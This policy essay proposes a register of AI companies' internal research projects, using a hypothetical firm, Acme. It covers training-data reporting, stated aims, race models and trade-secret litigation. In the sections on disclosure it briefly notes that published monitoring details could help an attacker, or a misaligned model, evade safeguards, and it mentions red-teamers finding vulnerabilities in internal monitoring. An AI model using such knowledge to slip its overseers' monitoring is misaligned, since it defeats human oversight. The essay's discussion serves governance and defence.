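Both duties depend on release, which would remain the main problem for a research register even if developers gave better answers. The European summary is due when a model goes on the EU market. AB 2013 applies when a system becomes publicly available to Californians, and it covers developers that build systems for "members of the public", which it defines to exclude a company's affiliates. If only Acme and its subsidiaries used the research agent, neither law would require Acme to publish anything about the agent's data.

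The agent might still appear indirectly if Acme trained the assistant on the agent's output and sold the assistant in Europe. The European form requires information about unreleased models that generated synthetic data, so the agent would belong in the assistant's summary. But the summary might come out a year after Acme built the agent, and Acme could describe the agent as a specialised internal model, much as OpenAI did. California requires developers to state only whether they used synthetic data, and they may choose whether to explain its purpose.

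Data from abandoned projects would not appear at all, and neither would most of the data behind Acme's 3,000 small experiments.

### What a project would report

A project's data report should focus on what the project added. If every entry repeated the description of the shared base model's training data, the new material would be hard to find among trillions of tokens of web text. A dataset that several projects use could have its own entry and identification number, like a shared training run, and each project would link to it. The project would then report four kinds of addition.

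A company would first report the data it had newly collected or licensed, giving its subject and approximate amount. The company could leave out the supplier's name, since a rival could hire the same supplier.

The company would name the model that generated any synthetic data, even if that model is internal, and say what the data was meant to teach. It would include the compute used to generate the data in its compute report. Naming the model would also show which model a distilled model imitates.

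Reinforcement learning needs its own heading. The model attempts tasks in an environment, such as a copy of a company's code with a bug to fix, and a program, another model or a person grades the result. The European form mentions human-generated reinforcement learning data and feedback from AI models, so a company that uses an ordinary program as the grader could argue that it has no data to report. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "reinforcement learning data" among the model's post-training data, but that label alone could describe data for training a maths tutor or an automated scientist. Environments are probably the best evidence in the data of what a company wants a model to do, because someone had to build or buy them for that purpose. Companies should report the number of tasks, their subject and their typical length. These would be harder to manipulate than the number of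 environments, because a company could count 10,000 coding tasks as one environment or as 10,000.

User data should include data from the company's own staff. The best training material for Acme's research agent may be its researchers' old experiments, code changes and corrections to the agent's work. The European form covers data from a provider's services and products, but it is unclear whether that includes tools only employees use.

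### One entry at three levels of detail

Suppose Acme has to report the data behind the research agent's post-training. The table gives three ways to write the entry, with invented details.

| Level | Acme's entry | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Synthetic data and reinforcement learning data | Nothing that distinguishes the agent from the assistant |
| Kind of task | About 20,000 tasks in designing and running AI experiments, most of which would take a skilled researcher one to five days. Programs grade two-thirds of them and a model grades the rest. Half come from Acme's own research records. | Acme is training a system to do its researchers' work |
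| Training recipe | Tasks begin with learning-rate searches on small models and progress to designing data mixtures. The reward is 70% improvement per unit of compute and 30% a grader's score for originality, using the attached instructions. | How to build a similar agent |

The most useful level of detail to report is the kind of task. It shows the aim, how long the agent is supposed to work alone and how much of the grading another AI system does. A rival would gain something from learning that Acme thought such tasks worth building, but would still have to create the tasks and find a reward that worked. Acme would lose less if it had already announced that it was building an automated researcher, as OpenAI has.

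Acme could try to make the entry vague by calling the tasks "technical problem-solving". A law could prevent this by setting a fixed list of subjects that includes AI research, and requiring developers to report that subject however small its share. A reporting minimum like the EU's 3% would be risky here, because a small set of well-chosen tasks can change what a model can do.

Some proposals would require more detail, down to individual works. The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would require developers to notify the US Copyright Office of the copyrighted works they used to train a model. An early draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would have let copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a developer didn't give them a list of materials. A novelist needs this level of detail to find out whether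 a company used her book, but it would add little to a research register. Acme's agent and assistant share a base model, so their lists would be almost identical, and the 20,000 tasks that set the agent apart might include no works by anyone outside Acme.

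## Reporting purpose and aims

Acme's 20,000 AI research tasks would reveal much about what the company was trying to build. A law could also require Acme to state its aim, but the company could truthfully answer in at least four ways, some much more revealing than others.

### Four meanings of "purpose"

The table gives an example of each meaning for Acme's research agent.

| Meaning of "purpose" | Acme's answer |
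|---|---|
| The capability the company seeks | Planning, running and interpreting AI experiments that would take a skilled researcher several days |
| The behaviour it trains the model towards | Keeping to the assigned question, reporting failed experiments honestly and stopping when told |
| The intended use | Helping Acme's own staff develop the next base model |
| The company's longer goal | Automating most of Acme's research by the end of 2028 |

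Any of these can change without the others. If Acme decided to sell the agent to other AI companies, the intended use would change but the capability wouldn't. The customer assistant might behave nearly the same way as the agent but have a completely different use.

If the law required only a "purpose", Acme could choose whichever answer sounded best, and could even sincerely describe the agent as safety work. OpenAI argues in its September 2026 post on research acceleration that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The capability is harder to present flatteringly, because an agent that can run a week of experiments can do so whatever the reason for building it. A register should therefore require the capability in every entry and have separate fields for the other three.

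### What current rules require

The EU AI Act has the most detailed requirement. Under *Annex XI* (2024), the provider of a general-purpose model must document the tasks it intends the model to perform, its key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and what it designed the model to optimise for. Full documentation of Acme's research agent would cover the capability, the use and much of the behaviour. Documentation of the base model might reveal very little, since pre-training optimises a model to predict the next piece of text.

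The public doesn't see these answers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers keep the documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The requirement also has the same limits as the Act's other rules on models, so Acme could argue that it didn't apply to an agent that only its own researchers used.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's "intended uses" when they deploy it. Even candid developers will usually give broad answers, because the law covers only models designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

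Since March 2022, China has required companies to publicise the "purposes and motives" of the algorithms that choose what users see. The requirement, set out in the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, translated in AGORA), covers only services that companies already offer. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also file details with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch and report any change within ten working days.

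The public entries are not very informative. The regulator published the first 30 in August 2022, and Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found them "almost completely devoid of meaningful detail". In its entry for a list of trending searches, the social network Weibo said it added up search, discussion and sharing, then multiplied the sum by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could have guessed this.

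Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* includes a translation of the entry for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The stated aim is to provide users with "high-quality content", which any video service could claim. The description of the method is a much better clue to what the company wants. There, Douyin explains that its model estimates how likely a user is to interact with a video, based on past clicks, viewing time, likes and similar behaviour.

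The regulator receives more information than the public does, including a security self-assessment. Companies may also have to name their training datasets, although Pekingnology reads those fields as optional and Sheehan and Du read them as compulsory.

Chinese officials test chatbots rather than relying on written descriptions of them. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers in 2024 and concluded that ordinary registration was largely a formality. A second filing, for public-facing generative models, was much harder because the authorities tested the model, sometimes repeatedly, before allowing its launch. Testing can't replace a statement of aims in a research register, because a company has an aim before it has a model to test.

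Even register entries with little detail can be useful. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) used China's register to track registrations over time and count them by type and company. They also mention critics who call registers "transparency theater", though they don't judge how well registers work. The counts need some caution because Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to a million yuan per registered algorithm, which gives companies a reason to register more.

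### Proposals to disclose training goals

In October 2024, soon after the veto of SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed four transparency measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI. Ball was a policy analyst who later wrote the draft federal law with the $1 billion spending trigger. They disagreed about SB 1047, but both thought democratic debate about AI policy was impossible if the public had "no idea what is being built".

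Two of the proposed measures concern aims and capabilities. The others would protect whistleblowers and require companies to publish their arguments that their models are safe.

Under the measure on capabilities, a company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability in a model, as measured by the company's own safety plan. It would not disclose the method. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

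The measure on training goals would have companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. OpenAI already did this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic did it in Claude's constitution. Kokotajlo and Ball gave three reasons for the measure. Users could tell whether a company had intended a strange behaviour, and researchers could study the cases where it hadn't. More readers would find more mistakes in the documents, as they do in open-source code. Most importantly, they thought people had a basic democratic right to know what principles guide systems that will operate throughout the economy and government.

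Neither measure would make Acme disclose what it wanted its research agent for. Acme would have to give the capability notice only once the agent worked, and only if its safety plan covered research automation. The published principles would describe how the agent should behave, such as reporting failed experiments honestly, but not Acme's hope that the agent would take over most of the company's research.

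Later proposals mostly require less disclosure or require it later in development. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require companies to publish their models' behaviour specifications. They would also like companies to disclose voluntarily how they divide compute between tasks, what data they use and how much research they delegate to AI, but they think public mandates should focus on risk management. Anthropic's proposed transparency framework would require a system card when a company deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one, which is too late to reveal a project's aim during development.

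The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026 that Fist and colleagues describe, is closer to the capability notice. It would require reports on internal models that had shown they could materially accelerate or automate AI research "when unprompted". Acme could argue that its agent did research only because staff told it to, and that the bill therefore would not cover it.

### OpenAI's target for 2028

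AI companies sometimes announce their aims without being legally required to. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman said OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reached the first target by its own measurements and was making strong progress towards the second.

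This is more specific than many legal disclosures would be. It has a date, and it lets the public know that OpenAI is trying to automate research.

But the 2028 target has no clear test. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It describes the automated researcher only as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, which would be a much bigger step. If OpenAI announced in March 2028 that it had succeeded, outsiders wouldn't know which description to use to judge the claim.

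Even the intern target is hard to check. OpenAI's definition includes tasks that take a few days, but one of its most useful figures covers tasks of four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of that length had involved at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the definition, which allows for human direction but doesn't specify how much an intern may need.

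The announcement also omits how much of OpenAI's compute goes towards the 2028 target, which training runs serve it and how many people work on it, so a reader can't tell whether this is OpenAI's main project or one of several.

Voluntary statements are also hard to compare. Fist and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's prediction that Anthropic "may be only 1–2 years away" from AI that autonomously builds its successor, and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, as saying that all the leading companies were "quite focused" on self-improving AI. One company has set a target, another has made a forecast and the third has commented on the industry, but all three may be pursuing much the same thing.

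### Getting past vague and open-ended aims

Companies required to state a project's aims might write something as vague as "advancing the capabilities of our models". The Chinese entries suggest that they would, and the problems with Britain's summaries of animal research suggest that they would be vaguest about their most controversial work.

A fixed list of capability targets would help. Each entry would name every target that applied, mark one as the main target, and explain the details in free text. For research automation, the list could include the three groups that Fist and colleagues use to measure AI's abilities: software and hardware engineering, generating ideas and running experiments, and setting the direction of research. Acme would select the second group for its agent. If it later selected the third, readers would know that it wanted AI to help decide what to work on.

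Companies can sort their own records using a standard list of categories written by an outsider. OpenAI, for example, used a classification devised by Epoch AI to sort its coding agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. That list covers stages of research rather than aims.

China's form already asks companies to choose an application scenario from a list and describe the algorithm in up to 200 characters. Combining a menu with free text doesn't produce good entries on its own. A research register would also need more specific options, more space and an official who sent back entries that could describe any project.

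Some research is open-ended, and a law shouldn't force companies to invent aims for it. It could offer "no specific target" as an option and require companies to report the compute in that category. Suppose Acme used 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP on small experiments and reported 1.2×10²⁶ of it as having no specific target. Readers would learn that a fifth of Acme's research compute had no stated aim. If a rival reported 3%, a regulator would have a reason to ask Acme why its share was so much higher.

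A shared model creates a different problem, because its developer could truthfully report every aim on the list. Baidu, the Chinese search company, has two filings for its ERNIE model, one for its consumer products and one for its business customers. Acme's base model could have many more. The entry for the pre-training run should therefore just describe it as general-purpose, and each later branch should have its own targets. The research agent's targets would be quite different from the assistant's.

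A company could still select every target to avoid revealing its priorities. The law could prevent this by allowing a company to select a target only if the team measured progress towards it.

### Comparing the stated aim with the work

A company can still report a specific aim that is false, or one that is true but unimportant. Even if the law punished false statements, it would be hard to prove that a company had lied about its intentions. The law could instead require information about the work that would seem inconsistent with a false aim.

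The most useful information is probably how the company judges the team. Suppose Acme files an entry describing a tool that helps engineers write code, but leadership judges the team by how many experiments the tool completes without human help. The measure gives a better idea of the project than the description does, just as Douyin's prediction of user interaction is more informative than its promise of quality. Acme could adopt a harmless official measure and use the real one informally, but its staff might then work towards the official one.

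The measures a project is judged by also make changes of aim easier to date. If a team that trains a bug-fixing model gradually becomes interested in automating research, nobody may be able to name the day its aim changed, but someone will know when leadership started judging the team by the quality of the experiments the model chose. The law could require the company to amend its entry at that point, giving the old aim, the new one and the reason. SB 53 similarly requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A research register should also keep the earlier entries, so that a company can't present its latest aim as the one it always had.

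Readers could also compare Acme's stated aims with how it used its compute. If Acme called the customer assistant its main aim, readers could see that Acme used 0.4×10²⁶ FLOP on the assistant's post-training and more than three times as much, 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP, directly on research automation. Acme could reply that the 2.0×10²⁶ FLOP pre-training run was mainly for the assistant, which would bring the assistant's total to 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP. The comparison wouldn't prove that Acme had misdescribed its priorities, but Acme would have to explain them.

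A developer's use of compute can also change while its research aims stay the same. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Total allocation hardly changed, and OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their work to other models. A reader who saw only the compute for each model might have concluded that OpenAI had changed its priorities.

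It would therefore be better to report compute by aim as well as by model. OpenAI has already done something like this. It reported that most of its Astra-class reinforcement learning runs between 20 July and 6 August, weighted by the chips they used, were intended to test safety and security improvements.

### A weak entry and a usable one

Acme could describe its research agent like this:

> Applied post-training. This project develops advanced AI capabilities to improve productivity in technical work and support safe and beneficial innovation.

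Every word could be true, and the entry could equally describe the customer assistant. A usable entry would be longer:

> **Research agent.** The main target is generating ideas for AI experiments and running them, and the second is software engineering. We are training a model to plan, run and interpret AI experiments that would take a skilled researcher one to five days. People choose the research question and approve large training runs. The model should keep to the question, report failed experiments and stop when told. Our own researchers will use the model to develop our next base model, and we do not plan to sell it. The project is part of our goal of automating most of our research by the end of 2028, meaning that AI systems will choose and run most experiments without step-by-step direction. We judge the team mainly by the share of 500 unseen research tasks that the model completes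 without human help. The share was 34% at the end of this quarter, up from 21%, and our target is 60% by the end of the year. The project used 6×10²⁵ FLOP this quarter, or 10% of our research compute, not including the base model's pre-training. We amended this entry on 12 May because we had made experiments the main target in place of software engineering, after an early version was unexpectedly good at choosing which experiment to run next.

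The second entry is about 200 words long, and the team's manager could probably write most of it from existing plans and reports. It covers all four meanings of purpose, so a reader can tell that Acme wants to automate its research even though the agent still fails about two-thirds of its tests. It also gives Acme's definition of the 2028 goal, which would make it harder for the company to claim success later by switching to an easier definition.

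## What should be public and what only a regulator should see

The public would learn from Acme's fuller entry that its research agent completes 34% of a set of research tasks and that the company aims to reach 60% by the end of the year. Acme's competitors and foreign intelligence services could read it too. A legislator has to decide whether each field should be published immediately, published later, published only as an industry total, or shown only to the regulator.

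### The case for publication

Outsiders find errors that officials miss or have no reason to look for. Anyone who compares OpenAI's public filings on training data can see that it reported crawling the web from 2013, before the company existed. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre could count the late results on ClinicalTrials.gov because the register is public. If sponsors had filed confidentially, only officials could have counted them, and they had little reason to draw attention to their own failure to fine anyone.

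Charnock and colleagues argue that publication also lets people check a company's later claims against its earlier disclosures, and that a company may improve its practices when a competitor publishes better ones.

Some arguments for publication only support disclosing information to someone outside the company. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has done this unless it discloses its data. But a regulator could check this through a confidential filing, without revealing to the public which material was dangerous enough to remove.

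The best examples of outsiders finding technical flaws also involve private access. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around safeguards after Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public versions of their systems. Publication seems most useful for exposing missing filings, inconsistencies and broken promises, which readers can spot without access to a company's systems.

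### Four kinds of information about internal models

Charnock and colleagues have the most detailed proposal for disclosing how companies use models internally. They divide the information into four categories and suggest a way to reduce the risk of disclosing each.

| Category | Main benefit | Main risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including benchmark scores and links to public models | Shows how fast internal progress is | Reveals strategy, such as a new pre-training run, and may push rivals to speed up | Tell regulators and auditors first and the public after a short delay; publish rounded or normalised figures |
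| Usage, including tasks and human review | Shows how serious an accident could be | Reveals workflows and attracts bad publicity | Publish a summary and give trusted outsiders the detail |
| Safety mitigations, including monitoring and how the company tested it | Lets experts look for weaknesses | Helps an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade the safeguards | Publish general methods and share specific safeguards through secure channels |
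| Governance, including banned uses and who has access | Shows whether staff could catch and report a problem | Embarrasses the company and may discourage it from examining itself | Publish a summary and keep detailed reviews confidential |

They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly, instead of waiting for a model's release. If companies can't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four:

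- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- what safety measures apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews

None of these would reveal how much compute a project uses or what it is for.

Their remedies are plausible because companies already publish similar summaries. Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its coding agents. But companies volunteer what they are comfortable sharing, so these examples don't show that compulsory disclosure would be equally harmless. Charnock and colleagues also let developers decide which details to publish until the risks are clearer. A disclosure law can't do that, because developers would have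 an interest in keeping the most important facts private.

The law should also treat the risk of embarrassment differently from the risk of theft or sabotage. If Acme's staff approved its agents' training runs without reading the requests, publishing that would hurt Acme's reputation, but the public would have good reason to want to know. The better argument for confidentiality is that a company might stop looking for problems if it had to publish everything it found. A law could reduce that incentive by requiring certain tests and making public whether the company had run them, while giving the detailed results only to the regulator.

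### Would publicity make companies race?

Charnock and colleagues warn in a footnote that a company might put more compute into automating its research after seeing a competitor do so. They think the overall risk is small, but an early model of AI races gives a reason to take it more seriously.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

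A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 1, a team minds losing to a rival as much as it minds a disaster. A large μ means capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

With two teams, the safety level depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose s = μ/2e. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team wins half the time anyway, so the cut also costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance at s = μ/2e.
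- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(1 + e). A strong team can afford more safety because it will probably win.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. With any more safety, its rival could profitably overtake it by cutting corners.

No safety level can exceed 1. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster for two sets of values.

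| What the teams know | High enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In the high-enmity case, suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.4 and 1.1. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, and the risk of disaster is 30%. If both capabilities are public, the leader can set safety no higher than its lead of 0.3, and the risk is 70%. Disclosure helps when the capabilities are 1.9 and 0.5, because the leader sees that it can't lose and takes no risk. With private information, it would have accepted a 5% risk.

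Private information is therefore dangerous when both teams are weak, since only then is the winner weak, while public information is dangerous when the teams are close in capability. As capability becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. If μ, the importance of capability, doubles from 2 to 4 in the high-enmity case, the risk falls from 33% to 8% with private information, but only from 42% to 23% with public information.

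Armstrong and colleagues emphasise the surprising result that more information can be dangerous, but in their model it can also reduce the risk. In the table, moving from private to public information raises the risk by about nine percentage points when enmity is higher and lowers it by 14 when enmity is lower.

These results depend on several assumptions. The team with the higher score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Each gain in safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. Nobody outside the race reads the information, so no regulator can punish a team for cutting corners and no voter can demand a limit. The starting point of complete ignorance is also unrealistic for AI companies, which already learn about each other from released models, hiring and announcements. A register would add to what they know but wouldn't make it complete.

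Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the first of these assumptions. In their model of two competing states, the better performer is only more likely to win. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The "decisiveness" of the race, m, measures how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, and 65% when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' model.

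In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6, and safer below that. Close rivals have less reason to sacrifice safety when doing so barely improves their chances, and a weak state that knows it is far behind has less reason to gamble. In both papers, ignorance of everyone's capability, including one's own, is never riskier than private information, and enmity increases the risk. The papers differ on how general the danger of publicity is. Emery-Xu and colleagues limit it to highly decisive races with high enmity, such as the last stage of work on a well-understood technology.

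They also find that if the losing team's tests can cause a disaster too, the risk rises no matter what the teams know. That is closer to the situation in AI, where several companies train and use powerful models at once.

Their historical examples include one race that secrecy made worse. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union only four. Accurate public figures might have prevented some of the American build-up. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States was only slightly behind and sped up its own satellite programme. These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, because the authors chose them to fit its four cases.

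Neither paper estimates m, the decisiveness of the AI race. If companies are close to automating research and a small lead would grow quickly, m could be high. If luck and new ideas matter more, it could be low. A cautious legislator would delay disclosure of the information that most directly reveals a company's lead, such as test results for unreleased models and plans for giant training runs. A project's aim reveals much less about who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that when agreements are possible, states can use information about each other to adjust their own behaviour. Companies would need to do the same under an agreed limit on the pace of research.

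### Theft and foreign intelligence

A register entry could help a spy decide what to steal, even though it would not contain the weights, code or training recipe the spy needs to obtain Acme's research agent. For example, if the entry named the contractor that built the 20,000 research tasks, the spy could target the contractor, whose security might be worse than Acme's. Details of the monitoring system would help an intruder avoid it, and Charnock and colleagues worry that a misaligned model could use them to avoid it too.

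A foreign government may learn about a project that is kept secret from the public. The United States hid the Manhattan Project from its citizens, yet Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. If a foreign intelligence service already knows roughly what Acme is working on, leaving the project's aim out of the register mostly hides that aim from voters.

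Confidential filing creates a security risk, because a regulator that holds every company's secrets is an attractive target. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require the government to protect filings according to their sensitivity. Leaving the most dangerous details out of the filings would be safer still. Acme could keep its weights, grading formulas and monitoring code on its own premises, and state in its filing only that these records exist and who is responsible for them.

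### Trade secrets and free speech in the United States

American companies can also challenge publication in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect. xAI claimed that the law took its property without compensation, forced it to speak and was unconstitutionally vague. It asked for an order suspending the law, complaining that disclosure "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops its models (quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*).

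A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage because the company has kept it from competitors. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI explains that trade secrets have counted as property under the Constitution's Takings Clause since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984, and that AB 2013 has no exception for them.

In *Monsanto*, a pesticide maker had to submit test data before it could sell its products. The Supreme Court held that the company had no claim over data it submitted knowing the government might disclose them, but could have a claim over data it submitted under an earlier promise of confidentiality. A research register would therefore be safest if it covered only future filings and specified in advance what the government would publish. But Monsanto got permission to sell a product in return for its data, and a company that only uses a model internally would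 get nothing comparable. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit ingredient lists that the state could publish.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to suspend the California law while its case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. He also rejected the vagueness argument for now, because xAI had used the word "dataset" easily throughout its own complaint, according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade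 Secret Defense*. Despite that headline, he did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

Mondaq points out that OpenAI and Anthropic complied with AB 2013 without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance reveals valuable secrets. But both filings were so vague that they only weakly support the case for a more detailed register.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state argued there that the law served "an important governmental interest" in informing the public, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited their court's decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI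 Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted. Questions at a hearing are an unreliable guide to the result, and even a win for California might settle only whether the law stays in force during the lawsuit.

One of the climate rulings could help with drafting a register. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, on 9 November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reporting of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Similarly, a state might be able to make Acme publish its own compute, but have more trouble making it publish its suppliers' compute or its opinion of catastrophic risk. The analogy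 is loose, and the block could still be lifted.

The free-speech question probably depends on what companies must disclose. American courts are generally more willing to let governments require plain facts about a product than views on a controversial subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The number of tasks on which Acme trained its agent is a fact, and the measure by which leadership judges the team arguably is too. Requiring Acme to say whether automated research is good for humanity would be much harder to defend.

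The consumer-protection argument is also weaker for a research register than for AB 2013, because nobody can buy an internal research agent. The government would have to rely more on public safety and on citizens' interest in knowing what companies are building. In its brief supporting California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as citizens as well as consumers.

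Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the case worth following because it previews constitutional arguments against disclosure rules. The rulings so far suggest that a register should have a fixed list of factual fields and let companies claim a trade secret in any of them. To make a claim, a company would explain exactly what a competitor could learn from the field, much as Judge Bernal expected of xAI. The regulator would keep the full entry and decide whether to allow the redaction, which would expire unless the company renewed it. Confidential filing is much less vulnerable to a takings claim than public disclosure, because a secret that the government protects keeps most of its value.

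### Confidentiality in the European Union

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects companies' secrets from being unlawfully acquired or used, but it allows laws that require companies to disclose them to the public or the authorities in the public interest. A company could still challenge such a law under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. Courts would weigh those rights against the law's purpose.

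The AI Act makes confidentiality the default for information that companies give to authorities. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The Act makes specific exceptions, such as the public training-data summary. Members of the public can request other documents from EU institutions, which can withhold them to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

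This approach would give companies more certainty than arguing over each filing. But the deletion rule would work badly for a research register, so a European register would need an explicit rule requiring the regulator to keep old entries.

### Publishing only the safety category

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation limits public summaries to safety, evaluation and oversight, because the group considers this information less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest. The government would publish periodic reports that combine the companies' data, and exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act would protect trade secrets in the filings.

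The group mainly wants evidence about automated research to accumulate where the government can see it, and confidential filing would achieve that. Companies might also be more candid with officials than with the public. But Acme would publish summaries covering only 5% of its research compute, the work it would be proudest to discuss, and nothing specific about the 22% that goes directly to automating its researchers.

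Showing filings only to a regulator defeats much of the purpose of public accountability. If a filing showed that Acme's agents had tripled the pace of its research and officials did nothing, nobody outside the agency and the company would know there had been anything to act on. Safety work may be less useful to competitors than other research, but publishing it can still do harm, because details of monitoring and known weaknesses are among the most useful to an attacker.

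An industry total can still reveal too much to rivals when few companies file. If three companies together used 5.0×10²⁶ FLOP on automated research, Acme could subtract its own 1.3×10²⁶ and learn that its two rivals used 3.7×10²⁶ between them. With only two companies, it would learn its rival's exact figure. The public, however, couldn't tell whether one company was responsible for most of the total. Statistical agencies often withhold totals that cover very few firms or that one firm dominates, and a register should have a similar rule.

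Whatever else stays confidential, the regulator should publish an account of its own work, including which companies filed late, how many redactions it allowed and how often it asked for corrections. This would reveal no research secrets and would make it harder to hide neglect like that seen in NOAA's weather register.

### A tier for each field

The table lists a proposed tier for each field of a project entry. The delays in it are judgments, because nobody has measured how quickly this kind of information loses its value to a competitor.

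| Field | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Project name, identification number and parent models | Public now | Lets readers follow work from one filing to the next |
| Capability sought, intended use and longer goal | Public now | Tells voters what the company is attempting without giving its method |
| Share of the company's research compute, in bands of ten percentage points | Public now | Shows priorities without exact figures |
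| Subject and typical length of training tasks | Public now | Provides a check on the stated aim |
| Human approval steps and share of pipeline changes that an expert reviews | Public now | Shows how much control people keep |
| Test results and targets for unreleased models | Public after six months | Current figures could reveal a company's lead |
| Exact compute, by project and in total | Public after a year | Recent figures reveal resources and efficiency |
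| Plans for large training runs | Public a year after the run ends | Rivals could respond to plans before the run starts |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Public only as an industry total | Shows the trend without revealing one company's costs |
| Company estimates of researcher hours saved | Public only as an industry total | Companies estimate them differently, so individual figures invite misleading comparisons |
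| Data suppliers, exact task mixture and grading formulas | Confidential | Could help a rival copy the project |
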